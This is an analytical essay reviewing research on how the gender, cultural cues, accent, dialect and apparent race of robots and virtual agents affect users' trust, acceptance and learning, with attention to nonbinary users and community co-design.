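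Ambiguity also seems to do less harm in some settings than in others. Torre and colleagues found no loss of trust when they gave robots an ambiguous voice, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant overall difference in trust between an ambiguous voice assistant and male and female ones. Perhaps people expect a robot to sound a little odd but expect the narrator of an advertisement to sound like a person. These studies may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Mohsenin and Munz had over 30 times as many participants as Torre and colleagues.

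De Cet's review found no consensus on whether people accept gender-ambiguous voices. In some studies, people called them annoying or artificial. In others, a notable number preferred them to gendered voices. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that women rated the ambiguous voice as friendlier and more trustworthy than men did. People preferred natural-sounding ambiguous voices to synthetic ones, which suggests that they sometimes object to a voice's quality rather than its gender.

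### What do nonbinary listeners think?

Companies often present ambiguous voices as a way to include people who are neither simply male nor female, but few researchers had asked those people about the voices. De Cet and colleagues played six ambiguous voices to 74 women, 74 men and 74 nonbinary people in the United Kingdom. Each voice introduced itself as a robot museum guide, and listeners rated it on 24 seven-point scales, which the researchers combined into five scores. The table gives the averages for three of these scores. "Aversion" combines how scary, annoying and frustrating a voice seemed.

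| Voice | Pitch (Hz) | Accent | Trust | Human-likeness | Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | 124 | British | 5.34 | 5.42 | 2.13 |
| Blue | 174 | American | 4.47 | 3.38 | 3.44 |
| Can_2 | 158 | American | 4.26 | 2.73 | 3.66 |
| Can_1 | 138 | American | 4.10 | 2.09 | 3.94 |
| Mini | 249 | Indian | 3.93 | 2.75 | 3.92 |
| Sam | 143 | American | 3.72 | 1.84 | 4.46 |

Nonbinary listeners were the most negative. They trusted the voices less and found them less humanlike than men and women did, and they felt more aversion than women did. Men and women gave similar ratings overall.

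An ambiguous voice won't automatically please nonbinary people. But the listener's gender accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust, compared with 21% for the choice of voice. A company would gain far more trust by replacing the voice Sam with Fable than it would lose by having a more critical audience.

The reason Fable did so well is less clear. It was the only voice with a British accent, and the listeners were in Britain. One wrote, "I like the British one the best (maybe because I'm British?)". Fable also sounded by far the most human, and it might have been less ambiguous than the others. When De Cet had people judge the same six voices for the drawing study, they consistently heard only three as ambiguous. Sam, the most balanced voice, was also the least trusted.

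De Cet and colleagues told half of the listeners beforehand that the voices were ambiguous. According to the paper's abstract, this made nonbinary listeners more critical, and De Cet later suggested that they disliked the word "ambiguous" because it implied that their identities were vague. But according to the results section, the nonbinary listeners who had *not* been told gave the lowest ratings for trust, and felt more aversion than those who had. If the results section is right, telling them helped, or at least did no harm. Either way, this experiment is poor evidence that the label offends people.

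The study also can't show that nonbinary people dislike ambiguous voices in particular. De Cet says that listeners also rated one male and one female voice, and generally preferred these to most of the ambiguous ones, but the statistical analysis covers only the six ambiguous voices. The nonbinary participants might have rated any synthetic voice just as harshly.

In an earlier survey of 1,010 people by Danielescu and colleagues, nonbinary participants rated the nonbinary voice much higher for trust and intelligence than the masculine or feminine one, according to De Cet and colleagues' summary. The nonbinary voice was Sam, the same voice that did so badly in the later study. Danielescu and colleagues had developed it with nonbinary and transgender people and used it to test representation. The two studies had different participants and asked different questions, so they can't settle whether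 nonbinary people like Sam.

A designer may want a voice to keep people from categorizing a robot, or to represent nonbinary people. The first aim can succeed even if no listener identifies with the voice. The second depends on whether the voice sounds right to nonbinary people, and much less on whether other listeners can categorize it. De Cet now thinks researchers should stop describing ambiguous voices as inclusive of nonbinary people. At a conference, an audience member asked De Cet why the voices were called ambiguous when "they just sounded like queer people".

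Offering a nonbinary voice as an option serves the second aim, but making it a robot's standard voice is riskier. Stolp-Smith and Williams found that transgender and nonbinary people saw some potential for genderless robots to make their identities seem more normal, but also worried about caricature, backlash and dehumanisation. If the only nonbinary voice most people heard belonged to a machine, it might not do much for nonbinary people.

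### Faces

For faces, the best evidence comes from Reina and colleagues, who told 359 people (120 men, 119 women and 120 nonbinary people) that the team was developing a virtual assistant. Each participant saw nine computer-generated faces, of which three were masculine, three feminine and three neutral. They rated each face's likeability, attractiveness, agency and warmth, and their own willingness to interact with it.

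The gender of the face made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Neutral faces did not put people off as ambiguous voices did in the advertising studies. But the masculine and feminine faces produced no stereotypes either, so the experiment could not test whether neutral faces reduce them. The researchers cropped the faces at the forehead and left out hair and make-up, so the differences between them were subtle. With only three faces of each kind, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

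Participants' own gender made a large difference. Nonbinary participants rated their willingness to interact at 2.77 out of 7 on average, while women averaged 4.20 and men 4.52. Nonbinary participants rated the faces' attractiveness at 28 out of 100, while women rated it at 50 and men at 53.

Reina and colleagues conclude that gender neutrality "may be actually detrimental" and recommend varied, customisable faces instead. Their results don't support the claim that neutrality is detrimental, because nonbinary participants also disliked the masculine and feminine faces, and there was no sign that they disliked the neutral ones more. But the participants' dislike of the neutral faces is a good reason not to promote such faces as a way of including nonbinary people.

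The researchers suggest that nonbinary participants may have objected to a range of faces that ran from masculine to feminine with "neutral" in the middle, or may have preferred faces that mix masculine and feminine features to faces that lack both. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment included no mixed faces, so it could not test the second.

Part of the gap may also come from how readily each group gives high marks, whatever the face. Nonbinary participants scored lower on questionnaires about sexism, and once the researchers took these scores into account, the gap was no longer significant for likeability, agency or warmth. People who scored higher for hostility towards *men* gave better ratings to every kind of face, including the masculine ones, and Reina and colleagues suspect that some participants tended to agree with any questionnaire item. The results could also mean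 that people with fewer prejudices refuse to judge a face by its gender, but that doesn't easily explain the higher ratings from people hostile towards men.

Nonbinary participants gave lower ratings in the experiment on voices too, but neither experiment shows that ambiguity was the reason.

There is less evidence on whole robots, but it is more favourable. De Cet cites an experiment by Warta in which participants preferred a humanlike, gender-neutral robot to explicitly gendered versions, and work by Otterbacher and colleagues in which people didn't find robots without obvious gender cues uncanny. However, Mooshammer and Etzrodt mention an Irish study in which people tended to match Pepper's appearance with a female voice, and a Japanese study in which people saw Pepper as a boy. These findings give some support to Keay's impression of how Pepper's gender varies between countries.

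### Should machines sound like machines?

A designer could also give the robot a plainly mechanical voice. Winfield's principle that designers should make it obvious that a robot is a machine would support this. Listeners who can tell at once that they are hearing a machine have less reason to wonder whether it is a man or a woman, and no human group has to hear itself cast as the servant.

Some evidence suggests that mechanical voices make people imagine less humanlike robots. De Cet reports that Mara and colleagues found people who heard a humanlike voice were more likely to imagine a robot with a nose or hair, while a less humanlike voice made them think of features such as wheels. The same happened with the ambiguous voice in the robot-building study.

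It is less certain whether a mechanical voice removes gender. Behrens and colleagues gave a robot a deliberately mechanical voice designed to sound male or female, but three of six participants called it ambiguous. With so few participants, this is weak evidence. A mechanical effect can also leave the pitch and resonance of the original speaker intact. C-3PO in *Star Wars* sounds like a robot, but few viewers hear it as female. To avoid the masculine default, a designer would need to start with an ambiguous voice and then make it sound mechanical.

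A mechanical voice also has drawbacks. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, which De Cet summarises, people expected robots to sound human and felt safer with those that did. This might matter a lot to a frightened patient, or to someone who lives alone and wants company. A deliberately distorted voice may also be harder to understand, especially for people with poor hearing, who are likely to be among the main users of care robots.

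But in the same experiment, people were more likely to follow advice from the natural-sounding robot even when the advice was wrong. They did not report trusting it more, so they may not have noticed the effect. This is a serious argument for mechanical voices in robots that give medical or financial advice, because people need to notice when such a robot makes a mistake. A mechanical voice could be worse in a robot that evacuates burning buildings, since people who hesitate to follow a wrong instruction may also hesitate to follow a right one.

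## Why might robots be made for a particular culture?

Even a robot with grey skin and a mechanical voice has to speak some language, and its makers have to choose whether it bows, waves or offers to shake hands. If they don't think about it, they will probably copy what people do where they live.

A robot can take its looks, its speech or its manners from a culture. *Looks* are the face, colouring, hair and clothes. *Speech* is the language, dialect and accent, and how the robot argues a point. *Manners* include how it greets people, how close it stands and how it makes a request. A robot can have any of these without the others. For example, a plain white Nao robot can bow, and an android that looks Japanese can speak English with a Scottish accent.

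The distinction matters because speech and manners are mostly software, which a company can update overnight, while a new face usually has to be manufactured. *S.E.A.G.R* (2026), a proposal for a greeting robot that takes account of culture and emotion, mentions an earlier project, CARESSES, which adapted speech and gestures to the cultural backgrounds of elderly people in care. If speech and manners provide most of the benefit, a company can sell the same body everywhere and avoid some of the arguments about race.

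### The case for local robots

People need to understand a robot, and this takes more than translation. Japanese colleagues say *otsukaresama desu* at the end of a working day. A robot that translated the phrase word for word might seem to be telling people they looked tired. Designers can easily miss such differences because their own habits seem natural. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites research showing that robots often reflect their designers' local assumptions about personal distance, communication and social roles, which can conflict with how people behave elsewhere.

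People may also accept a robot more readily if it suits their customs, though this needn't mean giving it a local face. Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction*, point out that Islamic tradition has often avoided depicting living beings, especially in sacred spaces. They think this could affect how people in Islamic countries see humanoid robots. If so, the most culturally appropriate robot for some users would look less human.

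Jessica Barfield, who also worked on the study of robot colours and jobs, argues in *You Say Robots Have a Race, Ethnicity, or Gender?* that a single design can't serve everyone fairly. Barfield asks whether people from Hispanic or Muslim populations would prefer robots with cues to their own ethnic background.

A robot that looks local can also challenge the idea that robots are Western. Nikolaos Mavridis led the laboratory that built the robot Ibn Sina in the United Arab Emirates. He wanted a figure who stood for science and philosophy and whom people in the region could see as "one of their own people", according to The Jerusalem Post's *World's first Arabic speaking robot constructed in UAE*. He compared the historical Ibn Sina to Leonardo da Vinci. The laboratory hoped to use the robot in workshops that taught children about Ibn Sina's discoveries. Sparrow thinks the robot's appearance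 made it a symbol of national achievement and reassured local people that robots need not be a foreign technology.

This argument doesn't depend on people liking or trusting the robot more. A child might learn from the Ibn Sina robot that great scientists came from the region, and still find it creepy. So experiments that measure liking can test the argument from acceptance, but they can't settle whether a robot like this is worth building.

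A robot can look Japanese or Arab without being an attempt at culturally specific design. Hiroshi Ishiguro's android copy of himself looks Japanese because Ishiguro does. Sparrow distinguishes such copies from robots like Ibn Sina, whose makers chose the appearance for what it would mean to the public.

Speech has become easier to adapt than looks, at least in English. For *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI*, Cumbal, Axelsson and colleagues (2023) could get English voices with Kenyan, Nigerian and Singaporean accents from Microsoft and one with a Hindi accent from Google. But a robot for people who speak Swahili or Hindi has to speak their language, and its software has to understand their answers. Ibn Sina's Arabic voice alone took a French company nine years to develop, according to The Jerusalem Post.

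### A name can be enough

Germans preferred a robot with a German name to one with a Turkish name in an experiment where the robot's looks, speech and manners were the same. Jarrett (2012), in *Robot prejudice*, reports that the 78 students also felt closer to the robot, and were more willing to live with it, when it was named Armin rather than Arman. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), who ran the experiment, add in the abstract of *Social categorization of social robots* that participants saw the German robot as more human. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt suggested that companies selling the same robot in several countries might give it a local name in each.

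The benefit of making a robot for a particular culture may have little to do with culture. In *Minimal group*, Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011) presented the robot Nao to 45 people as a member of their own group or another. In a *minimal-group* experiment, researchers divide people on a trivial basis, so the groups have no shared history or customs. Participants still rated Nao more positively, and as more human, when it belonged to their group. They also became more willing to interact with robots in general. A hospital might therefore get some of the same benefit by introducing a robot as a member of the ward's team, without giving it a nationality.

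Barfield's experiments also used fairly small cues. In *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent*, a small robot called Misty II told people about itself. People were very good at identifying the version with American cues and moderately good at identifying the Chinese one. In *Beyond Machines and Algorithms*, a dissertation based on four experiments, Barfield (2024) reports that people judged robots more favourably when the robots appeared to share their ethnicity, and that the American robot seemed more human than the Chinese or Mexican one.

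*Evaluating Biases for Robots Presenting with Perceived National Identities* (2026) found a strong preference for an American robot over Mexican and Chinese versions in two further experiments. All the participants identified as American, so they may have preferred the robot because it shared their nationality, because they found its accent easier to understand, or because they expect American technology to be good. Testing people in Mexico and China would help separate these explanations. If Mexicans preferred the Mexican robot, they would probably be favouring their own group. If they preferred the American one, as the Americans did, giving a robot a Mexican identity would do little to help people accept it, even in Mexico.

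### Bows and salaams

Trovato and colleagues tested 36 participants in Egypt and 25 in Japan. Each participant thought they were making two video calls to a laboratory in Tokyo, but they were watching recordings. In one call, a robot called KOBIAN bowed, greeted them in Japanese and introduced itself in English with a Japanese accent. In the other, a robot called AL-BIAN raised its hand, greeted them in Arabic and introduced itself in English with an Arabic accent. It said goodbye with a hand on its heart and a nod. AL-BIAN was KOBIAN in different colours, which the researchers had chosen to be unrelated to either culture.

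Egyptians who didn't know Japanese culture felt culturally closer to AL-BIAN, by 0.51 points on a five-point scale, and Japanese people who didn't know the Middle East felt closer to KOBIAN, by 0.61. The Egyptians replied to AL-BIAN's greetings 26% of the time and to KOBIAN's 13% of the time. The Japanese replied to KOBIAN 21% of the time and to AL-BIAN only 4% of the time. People who knew the other culture were in between on most measures, so exposure to another culture may reduce a local robot's advantage.

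Both groups also frowned, shook their heads or showed other signs of discomfort more often with the foreign robot. This evidence is weaker because the examiner who recorded these reactions also ran the videos, so he knew which robot was on screen.

The researchers asked separately about the robot's gestures, its greeting words and the way it spoke English. The table shows which robot each group preferred, and by how many points out of five.

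| Participants | Gesture | Greeting words | Spoken English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, unfamiliar with the Middle East | KOBIAN, 0.56 | KOBIAN, 0.72 | KOBIAN, 0.11 |
| Japanese, familiar with it | AL-BIAN, 0.25 | AL-BIAN, 0.17 | AL-BIAN, 0.42 |
| Egyptian, familiar with Japan | AL-BIAN, 0.22 | AL-BIAN, 0.08 | AL-BIAN, 0.77 |
| Egyptian, unfamiliar with it | AL-BIAN, 0.17 | AL-BIAN, 0.56 | AL-BIAN, 1.39 |

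AL-BIAN's English may just have been clearer, since even the Japanese participants who knew the Middle East preferred it. Averaging the two unfamiliar groups' preferences for their own robot partly corrects for this. If AL-BIAN's English was better by the same amount for everyone, that advantage raises the Egyptians' preference for their own robot as much as it lowers the Japanese participants' preference for theirs, so it cancels out. The average preference for the local robot is then about 0.75 points for spoken English, 0.64 for greeting words and 0.37 for gesture.

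This suggests that speech mattered more than manners, though both seem to have helped. Each of these two groups had only 18 people, so the order could easily change in a larger experiment. It is also hard to tell whether an Egyptian who prefers a greeting in Arabic does so because it is familiar or just because they know what it means.

Trovato and colleagues argue that comprehension can't fully explain participants' preferences, since language and ease of understanding made up only 42% of the reasons participants gave. They propose a better test, in which both robots speak a language foreign to the participants and only the gestures differ. If people still preferred the robot with familiar gestures, that would mean manners affect preference independently of comprehension.

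### How to persuade someone in Arabic

Adapting a robot's speech to a culture can also include adapting how it argues. *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (Andrist, Ziadee and colleagues, 2015) compared Arabic-speaking robots in Lebanon with English-speaking robots in the United States, with 96 participants in total. The robots varied in how much practical knowledge they expressed and how skilfully they used rhetoric. Skilful rhetoric increased a robot's credibility more in Arabic than in English. If this holds generally, an exact Arabic translation of a persuasive English script may not be persuasive.

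In a second study, described by Cumbal and colleagues, 32 people heard robots speak either the local dialect or Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official writing. In a travel-guide task, people were more likely to take advice from a robot that spoke the dialect than from one that spoke the standard language, provided it was knowledgeable and spoke well. If the dialect speaker was neither knowledgeable nor well-spoken, they were unlikely to take its advice. The quality of what a robot says therefore seems to matter more when it speaks a dialect. Adding a local dialect to a poor product might make people trust it less, though 32 people is a small sample.

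### Does a local face help?

The evidence for making robots look local is weaker. Cumbal and colleagues describe an experiment by Haring and colleagues in which Australian and Japanese people met an android that looked like a Japanese woman. The Australians then rated it more humanlike, likeable and intelligent than the Japanese participants did. They also trusted it more after an economic game. Haring and colleagues thought the Japanese participants might be more sceptical because they were used to robots. Cumbal and colleagues suggest instead that the android was more convincing as a Japanese woman to people who weren't Japanese.

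Makatchev and colleagues varied both the face and the behaviour of Hala, a robot with a mechanical torso and a face on a screen, to make it seem like a native speaker of either American English or Arabic. The robot's behaviour signalled its ethnicity more strongly than its face did. Participants showed no preference for the robot that resembled them.

Cumbal and colleagues tested looks and speech separately in an online survey of 80 people living in Sweden. Accents affected how competent and likeable the robot seemed, and participants mostly rated it as less competent when it had a non-Western accent, even when the voices were equally easy to understand. Pictures of faces meant to suggest different nationalities made no significant difference to perceived competence.

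The researchers then had 74 people listen to Furhat, a physical robot head, present an artist's life and work. It had a British, Chinese, Kenyan or Swedish face and accent. Its nationality no longer had a significant effect on competence, likeability or how much people remembered. Many participants complained about the robot's slow responses or mispronounced names, which probably mattered more to them than its nationality. Each version had fewer than 20 participants, so the study could have missed a modest effect of nationality.

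Swedish participants rated the Swedish robot as less competent than the Chinese one (2.87 compared with 3.75 out of 5, p = .011), although only about eight Swedes met each version. The Swedish accent may be the reason. The researchers produced it by having Swedish speech software read English text, which exaggerates the accent. De Cet, an Italian who lives in Sweden, enjoys a thick Swedish accent in English, but reports that Swedes are horrified to hear this and think the accent sounds awful. De Cet feels the same way about thick Italian accents.

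So a local accent in a foreign language can embarrass the people it is meant to please. Speaking their own language well is different, and it is what local users need from most robots.

### Whose culture?

A designer building an Egyptian or Swedish robot has to decide which Egyptians or Swedes it should resemble. *Understanding cultural preferences for social robots*, a survey of 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, found that preferences differed even between countries with similar cultures. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* cites work by Marchesi and colleagues in which people's individual cultural values were a better predictor than nationality of whether they would include robots socially. A robot designed for the average Jordanian might therefore suit many Jordanians no better than one designed for someone else.

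The robot Ibn Sina raises the same problem. AsiaNews' *Eau, the first interactive robot in Arabic is born* reports that it speaks classical Arabic, which people across the region can recognise but nobody speaks at home. The historical Ibn Sina was born near Bukhara, in what is now Uzbekistan, and historians usually describe him as Persian, though he wrote mostly in Arabic. Emiratis, Iranians and Uzbeks could all claim him, and some might dislike seeing him represent an Arab country.

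People with more than one cultural background are even harder to represent this way. Someone who grew up in Berlin with Turkish parents, for example, has no obvious choice between Armin and Arman. Obremski, Friedrich and colleagues surveyed research on robots and virtual characters and found that few of these robots and characters combined several cultures.

Making a robot's origin recognisable also risks caricature, because people can recognise a culture at a glance only from things they already associate with it, and many of those are stereotypes. The developers of the African American voice faced this problem when a general audience didn't recognise the voice without the colloquialisms they expected. Less stereotyped cues may also be too subtle. In Cumbal and colleagues' survey, only 25% of listeners identified the Kenyan voice as Kenyan, while 46% thought it was Nigerian.

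The risk is smaller when a robot is only for local people, who recognise their own language and manners without a costume, than when it has to represent a culture to everyone. Ibn Sina's turban and beard make sense on a robot that portrays an 11th-century philosopher in a theatre, but AsiaNews also reported a plan to mass-produce the robot as a receptionist and salesperson for shopping centres. In those jobs, it would look much more like a caricature of an Arab, and it would raise the problem of depicting a group as servants.

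Outsiders may also profit from a group's likeness. Suppose a foreign company recorded a few people from a small community, paid them for a day's work and sold robots with their accent to hotels around the world. The community would have no control over what the robots said and no share of the money. Many members would feel the company had taken something from them.

It is hard to say exactly what the company took, since nobody owns an accent and we let actors and novelists imitate people unlike themselves. A rule that only insiders may design a culture's robots would also have excluded Mavridis, who is Greek. He told Time Out Abu Dhabi, in *UAE robot*, that someone like Aristotle would have been an obvious choice for him. But he worked for an Emirati university, so a local institution could decide what the robot was for. Who controls the robot, who gets paid and whether anyone asked the people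 it imitates seem more important than the designer's nationality. Axelsson and colleagues similarly concluded from workshops with 22 people that designers should ask who a robot is built for and with, and who owns it.

### Tradition and gender in Japan

A robot can also preserve the parts of a culture that some of its members are trying to change. Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, argues that this has happened in Japan. According to MIT's *Jennifer Robertson Posthuman Sexism in Japan*, Robertson showed that Japanese roboticists give humanoids a gender based on rigid assumptions about men's and women's roles. Robertson calls these robots the vanguard of "posthuman sexism". In *Gendering Robots*, Robertson adds that advanced technology can reinforce ethnic nationalism, "traditional" families and conservative gender roles.

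Robertson, in *Gendering (Humanoid) Robots*, stresses that Japanese men and women, past and present, have been masculine and feminine in many different ways. Roboticists have chosen a narrow selection from these, so the argument is not that robots reflect a sexist Japanese culture. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), Robertson observed that female robots had slender bodies, slim necks and coverings that hid their machinery, while male robots had muscular bodies, angular jaws and visible machinery.

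The article finds similar stereotypes in American robots, so Japan's engineers are not unusual. It also suggests that designers everywhere may be nostalgic for an earlier period and give their robots outdated gender roles. If so, a "traditional" robot may reflect its designers' idea of the past more than how people around them live.

The experiments on acceptance can't detect this problem. If most people in a country are comfortable with women in supporting roles, a feminine robot maid may get excellent ratings there. In De Cet's comparison of Swedes and Italians, for example, participants matched pictures of robots to voices, or voices to pictures, and then discussed which voices they would want. Many of the Italians' reasons for liking female voices in assistants, such as kindness, were close to the stereotype that the Swedes objected to. A company that followed both groups' preferences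 would sell female assistants where people question that stereotype least.

Designers can adopt a culture's greetings without adopting its division of labour between men and women. A robot that bows in Tokyo and puts its hand on its heart in Cairo makes people more comfortable without harming anyone. But a robot that presents housework as a woman's job may make some people comfortable while disadvantaging women who want to do something else.

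### Can communities design their own robots?

One reply to most of these objections is to let a robot's intended users help design it. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026) recommends this, along with developing many local solutions instead of a universal one. Researchers have begun to apply the idea to migrants, who may need help with a new culture as well as recognition of their own. *Co-designing a Social Robot for Newcomer Children's Cultural and Language Learning* (2026) is one example.

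Community members can notice things that engineers miss. In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), researchers consulted people who support children with language disorders and children whose families have been forced to migrate. One participant thought a robot looked a bit like a *Star Wars* storm trooper and "could be similar to a soldier". A white plastic robot that seems futuristic to an engineer might frighten a child who has fled a war. Designers can correct this by asking someone who knows the children, without giving the robot an ethnicity.

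Community participation in design deals fairly well with appropriation, especially if the community can refuse the design or share in the profits. It also reduces the risk of caricature, since people are quick to notice when someone is making fun of them. But participants may not represent the rest of their community, as a workshop may attract those with the most time or confidence.

It also doesn't answer Robertson, because Japanese roboticists were already designing robots for their own country. The important question is who within the community decides. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine describes a picture of a pink robot doing several household chores at once, and points out that such a robot might free a woman from housework while still implying that the housework was hers. Anyone designing a robot for Japanese homes should ask the women who do the housework there, including those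 who would like their husbands to do more of it.

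## Should a robot resemble the person it serves?

A robot that suits most people in a country can still be a poor fit for the person using it. Two American children in the same Chicago classroom may speak different dialects. Some designers would therefore match the robot to each user's gender, ethnicity, accent or dialect.

Matching a robot to its user might help for several reasons, and each implies a different prediction. People tend to like those who resemble them, which psychologists call the *similarity-attraction effect*. If this extends to robots, people should like a robot more when it shares their gender or skin colour. A robot that speaks its user's dialect may also be easier to understand, but that benefit shouldn't depend on its face. Resemblance may also suggest to users that the makers had people like them in mind, which should matter most to people whom other products leave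 out.

People tend to design characters that resemble them. In *Exploring the Effects of User-Agent and User-Designer Similarity in Virtual Human Design*, Feijóo-García, Wrenn and colleagues (2024) had 481 computer science students design a virtual human to talk about mental health with students similar to themselves. The characters tended to share their designers' gender and ethnicity. But the instructions strongly encouraged this, and people who design a character that looks like them won't necessarily confide in it.

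### Children

Young children mostly choose friends of their own gender, so they are a good group to test for a preference for robots of their own gender. In *Age- and Gender-Based Differences in Children's Interactions with a Gender-Matching Robot*, Sandygulova and O'Hare (2018) had 107 children at a Dublin primary school meet the robot Nao once a week for three weeks. Nao played a card game with them, using a synthetic girl's voice one week and a boy's voice another. In the last week, the researchers asked the children whether they would prefer a boy or a girl robot to tell them a story. The table shows the answers of the 91 children in this analysis, as percentages.

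| Children | Same gender | Other gender | Doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, about 5–8 | 60.9 | 13.0 | 26.1 |
| Boys, about 5–8 | 76.9 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| Girls, about 9–12 | 21.1 | 0 | 78.9 |
| Boys, about 9–12 | 30.4 | 0 | 69.6 |

Most of the younger children wanted a robot that matched them, and most of the older ones didn't mind. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 74 children aged three to nine spent more time playing with a robot of their own gender at a museum. Playing time is better evidence than an answer to a question, because the children were free to walk away.

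It is harder to tell whether matching improves the interaction. Most of the younger children thought the girl's voice belonged to a boy, and only four of them identified both voices as intended, so a six-year-old girl might not notice that a robot was meant to match her. Among the few younger children the researchers could analyse, those with a robot of the other gender looked happier in the first ten seconds (73 out of 100, compared with 40). But since these children seldom heard either voice as female, the mismatched group was probably mostly girls with a male robot, and the girls may just have smiled more than the boys.

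Older children's mood rose slightly after playing with a matching robot and fell slightly after playing with one that didn't match (p = .045). Most of the other measures showed no effect of matching, so the mood result could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the question may also matter. Sandygulova and O'Hare cite a study by Ozogul and colleagues in which children aged 11 to 13 chose an animated tutor and strongly favoured one of their own age and gender. In Dublin, children of about that age could answer that gender didn't matter, and most did. If children prefer a robot of their own gender only when they have to choose, that preference is a weak reason to build separate robots for boys and girls.

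Even if children strongly prefer a robot of their own gender, that might not be a good reason to give them one. Boys and girls already spend much of their time apart, and a robot that always matched the child would add one more playmate of the same gender. The preference also seems to fade by about age nine, so a school loses little by ignoring it.

### An ambiguous face with a particular dialect

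Justine Cassell's laboratory built Alex, a virtual child that can match a real child's speech without matching the child's looks. Alex appears life-size on a screen and does science activities with pupils. Its appearance is ambiguous in gender and ethnicity, but its speech and gestures follow those of African American children aged eight to ten.

Cassell (2009), in *Social Practice*, explains how to design a face whose ethnicity and gender are ambiguous. The designers show a draft to children and revise it until Black and White children are divided over both. According to The Hechinger Report, Black and White pupils each say the character, Alex, is their own race, and boys and girls each say Alex is their own gender. If this is right, one ambiguous face can match everyone. But the article is a journalist's summary, and children can disagree about a character's race and gender without each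 seeing their own.

The ambiguous face also lets Alex change how it talks, as children do. Cassell recorded pairs of children building a toy bridge and then taking turns playing teacher and pupil. Children who spoke African American English used about nine dialect features per 100 words while building, and about four while playing school. Their teachers had said that nearly all these children spoke only the dialect and needed remedial help.

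The best evidence that dialect matters comes from a simpler experiment, in the project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants. Children recorded a science explanation for Jamie, a pictured character with a child's recorded voice, then heard Jamie give a model explanation and recorded a second explanation of their own. Jamie spoke mainstream American English throughout, African American English throughout, or African American English for chatting and mainstream English for science. Children's explanations improved more when they heard the science in African American English.

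This result supports comprehension over liking as the explanation. The Jamie who switched dialects still chatted in the children's dialect, so that version should have helped too if friendliness were enough. The benefit seems to have depended on hearing the science itself in the familiar dialect.

But a matching dialect isn't right for every lesson. In the same project, children who used a lot of African American English used less of it when their partner spoke mainstream English. A teacher who wants pupils to practise mainstream English might therefore prefer a partner who speaks it, at least for part of the day.

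### Race and ethnicity

The evidence for matching a tutor's looks to the student's is weaker than the evidence for matching its speech. Cassell describes a study by Moreno and colleagues in which college students said they preferred a virtual maths tutor of their own race and gender, but learned most from the White man. The pictures may explain this, because the White man looked professional, while Cassell describes the White woman as "ditsy" and the Black man as a "homeboy". Careless representation can make a tutor less effective, even when it is meant to make the tutor more welcoming.

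Baylor also found that African American students preferred an African American virtual tutor, but there was no evidence that they learned more from it. So students' preferences are a poor guide to how much they will learn from a tutor.

Matching is more promising in therapy, where people have to feel comfortable enough to talk. Liao, He and He (2020), in *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations*, randomly gave 212 people a chatbot with a persona of their own race, one with a persona of another race, or a control version. They found that a match in race, which they call *racial mirroring*, influenced how close people felt to the chatbot, how satisfied they were and how comfortable they felt disclosing things.

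The later and larger study in *Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Liao, 2021) complicates this. Just over 400 people talked to either one of eight human personas or a robot-like one. Racial mirroring made no significant difference to any outcome across all participants. It had an effect only among the 165 White participants, whose average ratings are shown in the table. The results for Black, Asian and Latino participants were inconclusive, perhaps because there were fewer of them.

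| Measure | Same race | Other race | Robot-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 3.47 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Satisfaction | 3.48 | 3.30 | 3.52 |
| Expected future closeness | 3.71 | 3.21 | 3.56 |
| Willingness to continue | 64.9 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Comfort with disclosure | 3.78 | 3.93 | 3.90 |

White participants felt closer to a White chatbot but less comfortable telling it things, which is a serious drawback in a therapist. Someone from the same background might also not offer an outside perspective, one of Liao's interviewees suggested.

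The robot-like persona did about as well as the same-race one on most measures, without the loss of comfort. So White participants may have been put off by a persona of another race more than they were drawn to one of their own. All these differences are small, and the statistics need checking because the reported 216 degrees of freedom are more than 165 participants could provide.

The results looked quite different when Liao let participants select, at the end, any personas they would like to use. Each racial group favoured personas of its own race. The preference was strongest among Black participants, who selected Ebony, a Black woman, seven times as often as expected by chance. One Black interviewee said she would probably feel more comfortable talking to Ebony because she could identify with her.

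This fits the idea that representation matters most to people who rarely get it. But Black participants chose Ebony from a row of faces, which made race easy to notice, and nobody has shown that they would benefit more from therapy with her.

For some users, being understood is a more basic problem than representation. Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, studied Black older adults from poorer backgrounds who used a voice assistant to look for health information. Code-switching means changing one's dialect or language to suit the listener. If people have to do this for a machine to recognize their speech, giving it a Black-sounding voice won't help and might be insulting. The company should improve its speech recognition first.

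Practical help can also matter more than resemblance. In *Black older adults’ perception of using voice assistants* (2025), participants considered an assistant that would guide people through recovery from cancer. They discussed its trade-offs but saw its value for patients without a carer. A patient who lives alone may care how the assistant sounds, but without it they would have nobody at home to guide them.

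### Nonbinary users and people who speak through a device

In the survey by Danielescu and colleagues, nonbinary people were significantly more likely than cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth) to prefer a nonbinary voice. This is compatible with nonbinary people's criticism of the voices in De Cet's experiment, since a person can want a voice that represents them and still dislike most of the voices that companies say represent them.

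The label for a voice may matter too. De Cet describes a survey in which nonbinary people listened to synthetic voices based on nonbinary speakers and described them with terms such as "nonbinary" or "any gender" rather than "ambiguous". A settings menu that offered "male", "female" and "ambiguous" would use a term these listeners didn't choose.

There is little evidence because researchers have rarely studied the question. None of the 35 papers in Perugia and Lisy's review reported any nonbinary participants. In Seymour and colleagues' review of ethical concerns about voice assistants, 22 papers looked at the experiences of a particular group, and only one was about transgender or nonbinary people.

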